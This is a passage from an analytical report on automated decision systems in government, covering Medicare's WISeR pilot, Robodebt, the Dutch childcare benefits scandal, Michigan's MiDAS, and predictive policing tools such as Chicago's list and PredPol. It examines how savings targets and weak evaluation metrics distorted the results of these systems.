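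The finding gave opponents a way to seek repeal, but in July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up their resolution. A House committee had approved a ban on funding WISeR in June, but that bill stalled. As of early December 2026, Congress had not stopped the pilot. The temporary government spending law expires on 11 December, and Hanson notes that opponents could use the next spending bill to stop WISeR. Levin-Scherz (2026) reports in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* that Democrats take control of both chambers in January and that a House Democratic task force has recommended ending the pilot.

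### A rushed start

Early figures on refusals are patchy. Two of the six companies refused more than 20,000 requests between them in the first three months, and Virtix Health, which covers Washington, refused more than it approved, according to EFF. National Law Review's *Willy Wonka and WISeR* (2026) reports early data from Texas showing an initial approval rate of 62%. These refusal rates look high, but CMS chose the services because it thought many were unnecessary, and many doctors were filling in the forms for the first time.

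CMS itself had doubts. In letters sent between January and March, it challenged four of the six companies:

| Company and state | What CMS raised | The company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, against a limit of three | Took full responsibility and said it had resolved most of the causes |
| Zyter, Arizona | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients | Blamed technical problems and a late start, and said clinical reviews were unaffected |
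| Virtix Health, Washington | Blank or incomplete letters, and patterns of denials that raised questions | None in the released records |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | Online portal still not working after an extension to 5 February | None in the released records |

Most of these problems seem to result from haste. CMS started the pilot six months after announcing it. About a month before launch, Innovaccer warned CMS that its own software was unfinished and not fully tested, and said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. A company paid for refusals earns nothing from automatic approvals, so the payment rule cannot explain that decision. In April, CMS postponed two of the planned services "to allow additional time for operational readiness", according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*.

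CMS had publicly announced a start date and promised savings, which gave it reasons not to delay. It is not known whether those reasons influenced its decision, but patients bore some of the consequences. In April, hospitals in Washington told their state association that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients had previously received within about two weeks. A medical office in Ohio reported that patients were calling in tears because of pain. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* (2026) describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma rancher who spent ten hours on the road over two trips to get one spinal injection.

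Other problems could have come from either haste or the payment rule. A blank decision letter may be a software fault, but a doctor who receives one doesn't know what to correct before resubmitting. If the doctor gives up, the company can be paid for the refusal. The "denial patterns" at Virtix are the strongest reason to suspect the payment rule, though CMS's letter did not establish that Virtix refused treatment that Medicare should have covered.

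The two causes should become easier to tell apart over time. Start-up faults should cause both mistaken approvals and mistaken refusals, and become rarer as companies finish their software. Harm from the payment rule should continue and consist mostly of mistaken refusals. CMS could test this more directly by having clinicians who do not know the original decision recheck a random sample of each company's approvals and refusals, including refusals that nobody appealed.

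### Fewer procedures, needed or not

The first study of WISeR's effects came out in *JAMA*, an American medical journal, in October 2026. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett used Epic Cosmos, a database of health records covering more than 300 million patients. They compared monthly use of the targeted services among traditional Medicare patients in the six pilot states with use in the rest of the country, over the two years before the launch and the six months after it. Their main results appear in the University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*, and Levin-Scherz adds the unadjusted changes from the paper:

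| Services | Change in pilot states | Change in other states | Estimated effect of WISeR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidural steroid injections | −7% | +14% | −15% |
| Other targeted services | −22% | −4% | About −20% |
| Services planned for WISeR but never included | −2% | +5% | Not significant |

The last row is the study's control. If something other than prior authorization had been reducing treatment in the pilot states, use of these services should have fallen there too. It did not fall significantly, which supports the conclusion that WISeR caused the drop. However, in the unadjusted figures, use of these services still fell about 7% in the pilot states relative to other states. If these were the two services that CMS postponed, they made up less than 1% of spending on the planned list, so a modest real decline would be hard to detect.

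For injections, the estimate also depends heavily on growth outside the pilot. Use fell by only 7% in the six states, and growth elsewhere accounts for the rest of the gap. Neprash and Barnett therefore have to assume that injections would have grown in the pilot states too. Two years of earlier data make this assumption easier to check but do not prove it.

The study cannot show whether patients needed the care they did not receive. A 15% fall in injections could mean that doctors stopped giving useless ones, that patients in pain went without, or both. Some of the missing injections may have been delayed rather than cancelled. Neprash has said that the researchers cannot yet tell whether the care was wasteful or necessary. To find out, they would need patients' medical files and a record of how the patients fared afterwards.

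The study also cannot isolate the effect of the payment rule, because in January the pilot introduced prior authorization, AI review and companies that receive a share of the savings at the same time. Prior authorization tends to reduce treatment however the insurer pays its reviewers. To measure the effect of the savings share, CMS would need to pay some companies a flat fee for the same work and compare their decisions.

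Between the first and second quarters, the effect on injections shrank from about 21% to 9%, while the effect on other services fell from 21% to 18%. The university suggests that the new process was working more smoothly, that doctors had learned what to write, or both. If doctors keep learning, the companies will have fewer requests to refuse and will earn less, which gives them a reason to look for new grounds for refusal. CMS has started to exempt doctors who win approval for at least 90% of their requests, beginning with Washington in July. This should spare careful doctors some paperwork and leave the companies with fewer cases.

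A price cut has also made refusals less valuable to the companies. Skin substitutes accounted for 83% of Medicare's spending on the selected services in 2024, according to KFF. Medicare paid an average of $1,470 per square centimetre for them that year. On the day WISeR began, a separate national rule set the price of most of them at $127.28 per square centimetre. A refusal that would have earned a company $4,000 at the old price now earns it about $350.

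The same price cut could make WISeR look much more successful than it is. CMS expects the cut to reduce spending on skin substitutes by nearly 90% across the country. Anyone who compared spending in the six pilot states before and after January 2026 would see a large saving, almost all of which would have happened without the pilot. Neprash and Barnett avoided this problem by counting procedures instead of dollars and comparing the pilot states with the rest of the country.

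## Benefit debts and savings promised in advance

CMS pays the WISeR companies only after they have refused something. By contrast, a government planning a crackdown on incorrect benefit payments often counts the savings in a budget it adopts before the system has processed any claims.

This changes how officials see mistakes. Suppose the invented benefits agency has given up about £1.66m of its yearly budget because it expects 230 refusals a month. An auditor then finds that 90 of the monthly refusals were wrong. Paying those claimants would cost £648,000 a year, which the agency no longer has. Without a forecast, it would owe them the same amount, but nobody would have to explain a budget shortfall. The forecast has become a target, and evidence of error makes it harder to meet, even if nobody in charge has an earlier decision to defend.

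### How Robodebt turned averages into debts

From 2015, the Australian government used a scheme popularly known as Robodebt to reclaim money from current and former benefit recipients. A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, investigated the scheme and reported in 2023. The commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), explains how it worked.

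Australian income support depends on what a person earns each fortnight. The Department of Human Services compared the earnings people had declared with the totals their employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures did not match, it asked the person to explain the difference online. If they did not reply, or confirmed the employer's total, the system spread that total evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year. It then treated the average as the person's real income in each fortnight.

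Suppose someone earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, loses the job, and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights while earning nothing. Averaged over the year, the A$13,000 in earnings comes to A$500 a fortnight. Under an invented rule that cuts benefits by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, the system would calculate an overpayment of A$200 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. The person would be billed A$2,600 plus a 10% penalty despite owing nothing.

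Officials had evidence of this problem before the scheme began. According to a summary of the commission's report by the Attorney-General's Department, an internal analysis in 2014 found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff worked out by hand. Some of those differences may have been small, so the figure does not mean that 95% of people owed nothing. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, also advised in 2014 that such debts might not be consistent with the legislation.

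### The savings come first

In May 2015 the government put the scheme in its budget, as the largest part of a package that it expected to save A$1.7bn over five years. The forecast of A$1.1bn in gross savings from the scheme assumed an average of about A$1,270 from each of 866,857 mismatches in three years of records. But staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing the ones most likely to involve large overpayments, and the commission thought those reviews had probably already found most of the money.

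The forecast also depended on doing without staff. Compliance officers used to read the file, contact the recipient and, if necessary, ask employers for details. The commission called the move to a mostly online process "critical to achieving the predicted savings". Officials left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. From September 2016, the department sent 20,000 letters a week. Its staff had once reviewed that many files in a year.

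The legal advice was a more serious obstacle, because changing the law retrospectively would have met opposition in parliament. The proposal that went to a cabinet committee in March 2015 did not mention averaging and stated that the way of assessing income would not change. The commission concluded that the head of the Department of Human Services knew this was misleading and stayed silent, knowing that the minister wanted the scheme and that the promised savings were impossible without averaging. She had told the commission it was an oversight.

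Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) later found that she had not engaged in corrupt conduct, but that two other officials had. One had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the proposal, and in 2017 the other had misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. The Commission did not refer either official for prosecution because there was too little admissible evidence.

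### Warnings that changed little

In 2015 pilots with 2,600 recipients, about 60% did not respond to the department, far more than the budget forecast had assumed. The system averaged the income of people who did not respond, so the low response rate was a warning that it would produce many unreliable debts. Officials drafted a brief on the results for the head of the department but did not send it.

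By January 2017, newspapers were running many stories about people with false debts. The department kept the scheme but restored a manual step before staff could use averaging. In the second half of 2016, about 20% of completed reviews had found no debt. Under the revised version, about 48% of people who received a letter had no debt. This suggests that the manual step prevented some false debts, though the department also changed other parts of the process and may have written to different kinds of people.

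The department also hired the consultants PricewaterhouseCoopers in February 2017. They had almost finished a critical report when, the commission concluded, the head of the department decided that they should not finalise or deliver it. The commission inferred that she thought the report would damage her reputation and the department's. That motive concerns reputation, but the link to the budget is clearer in the 2016 launch. According to the commission, the focus on savings and on keeping the promises made for the scheme meant that it was "never an option to stop".

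Outside checks did not stop the scheme either. A tribunal ruled in March 2017 that averaging was unlawful, but the department neither appealed nor changed its practice. In April the Ombudsman reported that the system raised accurate debts based on the information available, and ministers cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful. In August 2018 a private law firm gave the Department of Social Services draft advice against averaging, but nobody acted on it. The government stopped raising debts solely from averages in November 2019, two months after the Solicitor-General advised that averages alone could not prove a debt.

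### What Robodebt cost

The commission's figures show how far the forecast was from the result:

| | A$ million |
|---|---|
| Savings budgeted, 2014–15 to 2021–22 | 4,772 |
| Savings delivered (estimate) | 406 |
| Cost of running, suspending and winding back the scheme | 971 |
| Net cost to the government | 565 |
| Refunds to about 381,000 people | 746 |
| Debts written off | 1,751 |

The scheme delivered about 8.5% of the budgeted savings. Its costs rose partly because the online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to answer questions.

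On top of the refunds, the government paid about A$112m in compensation in 2022 under a first class action settlement, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The claimants' lawyers appealed against that settlement in 2024, after the royal commission uncovered new evidence, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475m. The Federal Court of Australia (2026) approved the agreement in June. About 125,000 people will share the money, SBS reported, which averages A$3,800 each. This settlement brings the scheme's net cost to about A$1.04bn.

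These sums leave out much of the harm. The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after being caught up in the scheme.

### Dutch fraud checks that had to pay for themselves

The Dutch tax administration, which pays parents a childcare allowance, received funding for its checks that came with a savings target. In 2013 the finance ministry prepared a business case that gave the administration €25m a year for extra monitoring. According to *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the Dutch House of Representatives' inquiry report, the administration had to recoup this sum every year by awarding fewer incorrect benefits. Its managers ran the benefits department on that basis until 2019.

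In December 2018, on her second day in the job, a new director of benefits had to postpone 1,950 objections by six weeks. The staff who should have handled them had spent the last months of the year on monitoring, so that the department could complete the business case and meet its savings target. The director had played no part in setting that target, but she had to approve a delay in correcting the department's possible mistakes.

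The rules on repayment made strict treatment especially profitable. A parent who made a small mistake, such as failing to pay part of their own contribution, could lose the allowance for a whole year. Suppose a parent receives €10,000 and makes an error worth €500. To reach €25m, the department would need 2,500 such parents if it cancelled the whole allowance, but 50,000 if it corrected only the error. This "all or nothing" approach predated the business case, and the country's highest administrative court accepted it until October 2019, but the business case gave managers a reason to keep it.

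The department also used a machine-learning model, trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications, that used several dozen indicators to select new applications for manual checks. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the use of this model had been discriminatory, because one indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. If officials labelled applications with minor paperwork errors as incorrect, the model would also have learned to select parents who make such errors. The inquiry did not examine this possibility because risk profiles were outside its remit.

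False accusations also came from sources other than the model. A special team investigated childcare agencies that it suspected of organising fraud, and the benefits department then stopped payments to whole groups of the agencies' clients before checking each family. A senior official told colleagues that 80% of these clients were "bad" and 20% "good", but later testified that he had assumed the percentages. In February 2014 managers also lowered the threshold for stopping payments from "serious" to "reasonable" doubt, without changing the model.

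The benefits director at the time said managers had made that change because staff were under great pressure to tackle fraud, which he believed was widespread. Political pressure had grown after the press exposed a Bulgarian gang that had used fake addresses to obtain Dutch benefits. The savings target therefore explains only part of the scandal. The director also said the revenue in the business case came from regular checks, such as finding applicants who did not live in the Netherlands.

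The administration wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). Social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families, though that figure does not show how many removals the accusations caused.

Compensation has also been hard to target. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports on a newspaper investigation that found the ministry had compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not victims. At €30,000 each, those payments would total €600m, or 24 times the annual savings in the business case.

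### Automatic fraud findings in Michigan

In Michigan, a US$47m computer system called MiDAS decided whether people claiming unemployment benefits had committed fraud. It flagged 53,633 cases between late 2013 and mid-2015. The state reviewed some of them and found that 93% of the findings were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The Associated Press (2017) specified that this rate was for cases the computer had decided.

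The state then reviewed about 28,000 fraud cases from the same years. By May 2017 it had reversed 47.5% of those it had examined that year, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Neither rate necessarily holds for all the flagged cases. Reversing a fraud finding also doesn't prove that the original payment was correct, because people can receive too much through an honest mistake.

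One cause was a fault in importing data, so the system often accused people without all the information it needed, as Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reported. For nearly two years, nobody actively supervised its decisions. Innocent people faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

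An agency that can fine people can collect more from a false accusation of fraud than from an ordinary refusal of benefits, so it has a reason not to look for mistakes. But the data fault would have produced false findings regardless of what the agency hoped to collect. The Michigan case is therefore strong evidence of what happens when nobody reviews a system's outputs, but much weaker evidence that a need for money was the reason.

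### Why fixed rules still matter for AI

Robodebt and MiDAS ran on fixed rules that people wrote, not on models that learn from data. They are still relevant to AI because their errors caused harm through choices that every deployer makes, such as whether to have a person check an output and whether to count a disputed debt as a saving.

The fault in Robodebt was also unusually easy to see. Anyone who had worked for half a year could show that an annual average misrepresented their income, yet the government defended the method for almost three years after public criticism began. A learned model may combine dozens of indicators, which would make it much harder for a claimant to show where it went wrong. But a learned model is easier to control in one respect, because a deployer can raise its threshold or send only the highest scores to reviewers, whereas averaging gave Australian officials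 no measure of how likely each debt was to be real.

### The case for forecasts

Governments have good reasons to look for incorrect payments and to forecast what they will recover. The UK government puts the cost of benefit fraud and error at around £10bn a year. The Bulgarian gang was real, although the Australian commission found that fraud in Australia's benefits system was minuscule. A finance ministry cannot plan spending without estimating what a policy will save. A department that asks for €25m to hire inspectors should say what the public will get for it.

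Mark Rutte, then the Dutch prime minister, found a business case acceptable but called a hard target unwise. The two differ in what happens when results fall short. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions could tell MPs how little its model for advances had directly saved, and Amsterdam abandoned a welfare model after a pilot. The Dutch benefits department, by contrast, moved staff away from objections to meet its target.

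Forecasts would also do less harm if someone tested them before they entered a budget. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments record the assumptions and data behind the savings they expect from compliance measures, and give them to the finance department to test. A tester could have asked why Robodebt's hundreds of thousands of old mismatches were expected to yield so much when staff had already reviewed the most promising files.

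### Britain's bank account checks

A new British scheme also has a published savings forecast. The Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act, which became law in December 2025, lets DWP require banks to check accounts that receive any of three benefits, including Universal Credit, and report those that appear to break the eligibility rules. For example, people with more than £16,000 in savings generally cannot receive Universal Credit. Like Robodebt, the scheme applies a fixed rule to data from outside the department.

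The government expects the legislation to save £1.5bn over five years, or £300m a year, according to GB News' *DWP confirms when it will start monitoring bank accounts*. Flanagan's *Can the DWP really check your bank account?* reports that DWP attributes £9.5bn to fraud and error, so the expected annual saving is about 3% of that amount. The forecast covers all the measures in the legislation, so it does not show how much of the saving must come from the bank checks.

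The scheme has protections that Robodebt lacked. Parliament debated and approved the powers first, whereas Australian officials hid the need for a new law. Banks may not share details of transactions, and DWP cannot look inside the accounts. The legislation also provides for an independent reviewer. In a briefing on amendments from the House of Lords, the campaign groups Big Brother Watch and JUSTICE (2025) supported one requiring a person to be involved in any decision to change a benefit. They also backed widening the reviewer's role to include looking for unintended harm to claimants.

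A match can still be misleading, because some savings do not count towards the £16,000 limit. If banks checked 5 million accounts and wrongly matched 1% of them, DWP would receive the names of 50,000 people who had broken no rule. The child poverty charity CPAG (2025) warned that more innocent families would face investigations, and that suspending their benefits could leave them destitute. The Act also lets DWP recover overpayments directly from bank accounts, which makes a mistaken debt more dangerous.

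Whether the forecast becomes a target will depend on what DWP counts. A savings total can look good even when many of the checks fall on people whose claims are correct, as with DWP's Targeted Case Review. For the bank checks, DWP could publish how many matches led to no change in benefit, and subtract from its savings any money it later had to pay back.

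## Police use of predictions and alerts

A benefits agency can check old payslips to find out whether it billed someone wrongly. A police force has more trouble checking a prediction of crime, because acting on the prediction changes what happens. Suppose software picks out a street corner and the force sends a patrol car. If the night passes quietly, the force can say that the patrol deterred a crime. If an officer makes an arrest, the force can say that the software was right. Either claim may be true, but the force can report a success in both cases.

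In 2009 the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, funded seven agencies to develop predictive models, according to R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*. Two years later the institute backed trials in Chicago and in Shreveport, Louisiana, with the research organisation RAND as evaluator. Two prominent systems from that period, Chicago's Strategic Subject List and the patrol software PredPol, have since closed, but detailed records of both remain.

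### Chicago's list of people at risk

In March 2013 the Chicago Police Department used a model built by researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology to list the 426 people it considered most at risk of involvement in gun violence. The first version of the model identified people who had been arrested with someone who later became a murder victim, or with someone who had been arrested with such a victim. It gave more weight to recent arrests.

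The department planned to give each district commander the 20 highest-scoring names in the district, plus anyone with the model's maximum score. This made the threshold depend partly on the length of the list. Quieter districts listed people with lower scores, while headquarters left out some people with high ones. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, used this unevenness to evaluate the pilot for RAND. They started with 17,754 unlisted people who had links to murder victims, and weighted them to resemble the listed people in age, arrest record and most other respects. They then compared the two groups over a year:

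| Outcome | Listed people relative to comparison group (1 = same) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Victim of a shooting | 0.80 | No |
| Victim of a murder | 1.04 | No |
| Arrested for murder | 1.57 | No |
| Arrested for a shooting | 2.88 | Yes |
| Arrested for anything | 1.22 | No |
| Contact with police recorded on a card | 1.48 | Yes |

The department meant the list to prevent shootings, and there is no sign that it did. But only three people on the list were murdered that year, too few for the study to detect a modest benefit.

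Murders across the city did fall by about four a month after the list began, but the decline had started before the list existed. When Saunders and colleagues reran the analysis as if the list had begun in any one of the previous six months, they found an even larger fall. A department looking for good news could have cited the first result without checking for an earlier decline.

The increase in shooting arrests is based on nine arrests of listed people, compared with five in the matched group. It was the only statistically significant result among five measures of violence, and it would narrowly lose significance under a strict correction for five tests. If the increase is real, the way officers used the list may explain it. Commanders had almost no instructions, and nobody mentioned the list at 33 of the 48 presentations the researchers watched in management meetings. Most districts simply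 told officers to make contact with the people on it.

That extra contact did not account for the extra shooting arrests. The police department's explanation to the researchers was that officers looked through the list for possible suspects after a shooting. Chicago magazine noted that the police superintendent, about two years after the pilot, denied that the list was a way to target people for arrest. Practice may have changed by then, but during the pilot officers seem to have used a list of people at risk to look for suspects.

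### Arrests as proof

By 2016 the department said that 80% of the people arrested over shootings were on its list, which had grown to more than 1,000 names. RAND's *Pitfalls of Predictive Policing* (2016) pointed out that nobody had independently verified the figure. Even if the figure was correct, the list could have raised it by leading police to suspect the people on it.

Suppose people on a list commit 40 of a city's 100 shootings, and detectives have time to solve 30. If detectives give every case the same attention, they solve 12 of the shootings by listed people and 18 of the others, so 40% of those they arrest are on the list. If they check the list first, they might solve 24 of the shootings by listed people and only 6 of the others, so 80% of those they arrest are on the list. The percentage has doubled even though the list is no better at predicting, detectives have solved no more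 cases, and they haven't arrested anyone innocent.

The department also said that three in four shooting victims were on the list. Detectives don't choose the victims, so their methods can't have produced this figure, but it does depend on who counted as being on the list. The later model scored everyone whom police had arrested in the previous four years, which was 399,412 people by July 2018, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). In the pilot year, the original list of 426 people contained three of the 405 murder victims, while 79% of the victims had a criminal record. A list of everyone with a record would therefore have contained about four in five victims, but it wouldn't have helped police decide whom to protect.

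The listed people were still more than 200 times as likely to be murdered as residents without a criminal record, but only 0.7% of them were murdered over the year. RAND calculated that a list twice as accurate, combined with help that prevented 30% of the murders of people on it, would save fewer than two lives a year.

In *CPD Welcomes the Opportunity to Comment on Recently Published RAND Review* (2016), the police department replied that the findings were outdated. It was already using the fifth version of the model, which it called more than three times as accurate as the first. It also objected that RAND had tested what police did with the list, not the model itself. That was true, and Saunders and colleagues had said so themselves. But a more accurate model would not show that police had learned how to prevent shootings.

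The department said repeated quantitative evaluations had shown the model to be very accurate. The inspector general later found that neither the department nor RAND had evaluated versions two to five, so the evaluations the department cited may have been the developers' own tests. A deployer can always call the latest evaluation out of date if it changes its model faster than anyone can evaluate it.

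The scores came into wider use. From March 2015 officers referred to them in arrest reports, and the county sheriff's office gained access that July. Few people seem to have understood what the scores meant. One district commander guessed that 95% of the people with a score were gang members or associates, but police had identified only 16% as gang members. The department did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019. It closed the programme in November 2019, a month after its federal funding ended.

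Federal grants of $3.8m had paid for the models, so the city had less of its own spending to justify. But it had shown the system to police departments around the country, and the need to protect its reputation may help explain why the department defended the list so firmly in public. Reputation is a weaker explanation for how officers used the list, because they had shootings to solve and hardly anyone had told them what else to do with the names.

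Los Angeles ran a similar programme as part of Operation LASER. Each participating area had to keep at least 12 "chronic offenders" on its list, however many dangerous people lived there. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) found that the programme's goal had drifted from removing offenders to deterring them. If nobody settles which goal applies, almost any record can look like progress, because an arrest can count as successful removal and the absence of one as successful deterrence.

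### Patrol boxes in Los Angeles

PredPol made predictions about places instead of people. It divided a city into squares 150 metres wide and marked those where crime seemed most likely during the next shift. Officers were to spend their spare time on shift in the marked squares, or "boxes", so that people would see them there.

The method came from the study of earthquakes, which tend to set off aftershocks. The software calculated the expected rate of crime in each box as:

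rate = *μ* + the sum, over past crimes in the box, of *θωe*<sup>−*ωs*</sup>

Here *μ* is the box's usual rate, *s* is the number of days since a past crime, *θ* is the average number of further crimes each crime sets off, and *ω* determines how quickly the effect fades. With invented values of *θ* = 0.2 and *ω* = 0.1, a burglary initially adds 0.02 expected crimes a day, an amount that halves about every seven days. The formula uses only the times and places of recorded crimes.

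*Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) tested predictive policing software against human analysts. Two of the researchers, George Mohler and Jeffrey Brantingham, were co-founders and directors of the company PredPol, and another worked for the Los Angeles police. The design was still strong. On each of 510 test days across three police divisions, a random draw decided whether officers received maps with boxes chosen by the software or by an analyst. The maps looked the same, and neither the officers nor their commanders knew that there were two kinds.

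The researchers also ran a test in Kent, England, in which officers never saw the predictions, so its results reflected the quality of the predictions and not the effect of acting on them. Across the accuracy tests, the software's boxes contained 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts' boxes.

According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, crime fell by an average of 7.4% for every 1,000 minutes that Los Angeles officers patrolled boxes chosen by the software. The effect of patrolling boxes chosen by analysts was less than half as large and not statistically significant.

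The random draw determined the map but not how many minutes officers spent in the boxes. On high-crime days, officers answer more calls and have less time to patrol the boxes, so patrol time would be lower when crime was higher even if patrols deterred nobody. This problem should also have affected the analysts' days, where the link was weaker, so it probably doesn't explain the whole result.

In RAND's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment*, Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood tested predictions of high-risk blocks against the usual maps of crime hot spots and found no reduction in property crime. The approach may not work, the trial may have been too small, or some districts may not have carried out the plan.

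By 2018 police in Los Angeles were tracking how long officers spent in PredPol boxes, a measure they called "dosage". The department's main dashboard showed 28,264 hours that year, 41% more than in 2017, while vehicle crime fell by 3%. A commander could easily present the fall in crime as a result of the extra hours. But the inspector general found that PredPol's own website gave quite different hours. The dashboard showed 3,877 hours for one area where the website showed 901, and 9 hours for another where the website showed 373.

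Officers' visits were also short. About 74% of the 24,247 visits that PredPol logged in January 2019 lasted less than a minute, so most officers were probably just driving past. The most visited box, with 458 visits, contained a police facility. The inspector general found the same problem on a larger scale in Operation LASER's patrol zones, where cars parked at police facilities accounted for up to a third of the recorded hours.

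These look like mapping errors, and there is no evidence that officers used them to inflate the figures. But dosage measures how much people use a system, so it would have risen just as fast if the boxes had been in the wrong places. PredPol was supplying its software free at the time, so the department could have reported rising use without any pressure to justify a purchase.

The inspector general could not tell whether PredPol had reduced crime, and recommended that the department seek independent evaluations. Seven months later, police leaders announced changes to the programme, the Los Angeles Times (2019) reported. The chief, Michel Moore, said the department still needed location-based strategies and would adjust its programmes when necessary.

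### Predictions nobody followed

The Markup was able to test PredPol's crime predictions in ordinary use because police in Plainfield, New Jersey, ignored the software. PredPol, which renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, maintained that patrols deterred crime in its boxes, the areas where the software predicted crime. *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) explains that if police had visited a box and no crime was reported there, the prediction therefore could not be counted as wrong. The journalists needed to know which boxes officers had not visited, and of the 38 police departments they asked, only Plainfield supplied enough data.

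Plainfield officers visited 129 of 23,760 predicted locations in about ten months of 2018, and the department said those visits were coincidences. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) compared the remaining 23,631 predictions with reported crimes. Fewer than 100 matched a reported crime in type, place and shift, a success rate below 0.5%. The rate for burglaries was 0.1%.

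The rate was bound to be low, because the software made about 80 predictions a day and Plainfield never recorded more than 22 crimes of any kind in one day. If each crime could match only one prediction, at least 58 of the 80 would have been wrong even on the day with the most crimes. Victims also fail to report many crimes, but doubling the number of matches would still leave the rate below 1%. Officers could therefore expect to find little crime by following the predictions, though an analyst might not have done better, because crime in one small place during one shift is rare.

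The company's website nevertheless quoted a sergeant at the same department praising the software. He described a robbery ten feet from a predicted location and said he trained more than 100 officers to patrol the boxes. The captain who spoke to The Markup didn't recognise the incident and doubted that the department had used the software at all. The sergeant's story could still be true, since dozens of the more than 23,000 predictions matched a crime and a vendor can base an advertisement on a single match.

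The department paid $20,500 for the first year and $15,500 for an extension, then dropped the software. The captain said the money might have been better spent on a mentoring programme for young people. The department had got little from the software, but admitted this only after the contract was over.

Over time, Geolitica told customers less about prediction. In 2022 it offered the police in San Ramon, California, three levels of service, and only the most expensive included automated patrol guidance. The other two included features such as maps of where officers had spent their time, and San Ramon bought the cheapest. Geolitica closed at the end of 2023, and SoundThinking, a police technology company formerly called ShotSpotter, hired its engineers and took over its customers. SoundThinking said it had not bought any of the crime prediction technology.

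### When crime records follow patrols

Plainfield's officers didn't follow the predictions, so the predictions had little influence on the town's crime records. When officers do follow predictions, the software can learn from crime records produced by the patrols it prompted.

Suppose two areas each have 200 crimes a month. Police record only the crimes that patrols find, and each patrol finds ten a month. Last month, by chance, police recorded 60 crimes in area A and 40 in area B. The table shows what happens if the force divides its ten patrols in proportion to recorded crime, or sends them all to the area with more recorded crime.

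| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual crimes each month | 200 | 200 |
| Crimes recorded last month | 60 | 40 |
| Patrols in proportion to recorded crime | 6 | 4 |
| Crimes recorded this month | 60 | 40 |
| Patrols if all go to the higher total | 10 | 0 |
| Crimes recorded this month | 100 | 0 |

Under the proportional rule, the software predicts that 60% of crime will be in area A. Police then record 60% of crime there, so a manager who checks the prediction against police records will find it exactly right. Under the other rule, area B appears to have no crime.

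*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models patrol decisions as random draws from an urn, with red balls for crimes recorded in area A and black balls for those in area B. Police draw a ball to decide which area to patrol, put it back, and add another of the same colour if they find a crime. If the two areas have equal crime, police never learn this, however long the process runs. The long-run share of patrols in area A is instead a random draw from a beta distribution set by the starting numbers of balls. With six red balls and four black ones at the start, the share averages 60% across runs but could easily settle anywhere between 30% and 86%.

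The problem is worse when there is a small real difference between the areas. If a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one area and an 11% chance in the other, the model eventually sends every patrol to the second area, although dividing patrols in proportion to those chances would send it only about 52%.

Calls from residents weaken this effect, because people report crimes whether or not a patrol is nearby. Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the second area about 54% of patrols if residents' reports and patrols' discoveries carry equal weight, and 62% if residents' reports carry a tenth of the weight.

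How much a feedback loop matters therefore depends on the crime. Police find out about drug offences largely by looking for them, and Ensign and colleagues cite a simulation of drug policing in Oakland, California, in which PredPol's method kept sending officers back to the same neighbourhoods. The loop was probably much weaker in Los Angeles than in the simulation. The department there used PredPol for vehicle theft and for burglary and theft from vehicles, which owners usually report themselves, and officers who drive through a box in less than a minute will not discover many crimes.

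In simple cases, a force can correct for this by dividing recorded crimes by patrols. In the table, that gives ten per patrol in both areas, so they are equal. The method fails if area B gets no patrols, so the force has to keep sending some officers to places the software rates as safe. Those patrols are the only way to find out whether the software is right, but they can be hard to defend to a commander who wants officers where the crime is.

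### Accuracy measured by complaints

Some police systems raise alerts about events that may have just happened. Suppose a vendor installs microphones that alert the police to possible gunfire. Someone has to decide which alerts were wrong, and the easiest method is to count every alert as correct unless the police complain about it.

Let *e* be the share of alerts that are wrong, and *r* the share of those errors that the police report to the vendor. The vendor then hears about a share *re* of all alerts, and calculates its accuracy as:

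reported accuracy = 1 − *re*

If 40% of alerts are wrong and the police report 5% of the errors, then out of 10,000 alerts, 4,000 are wrong and the vendor hears about 200. Counting only those 200 as errors gives a reported accuracy of 98%.

| Alerts that are wrong (*e*) | Errors that police report (*r*) | Actual accuracy | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
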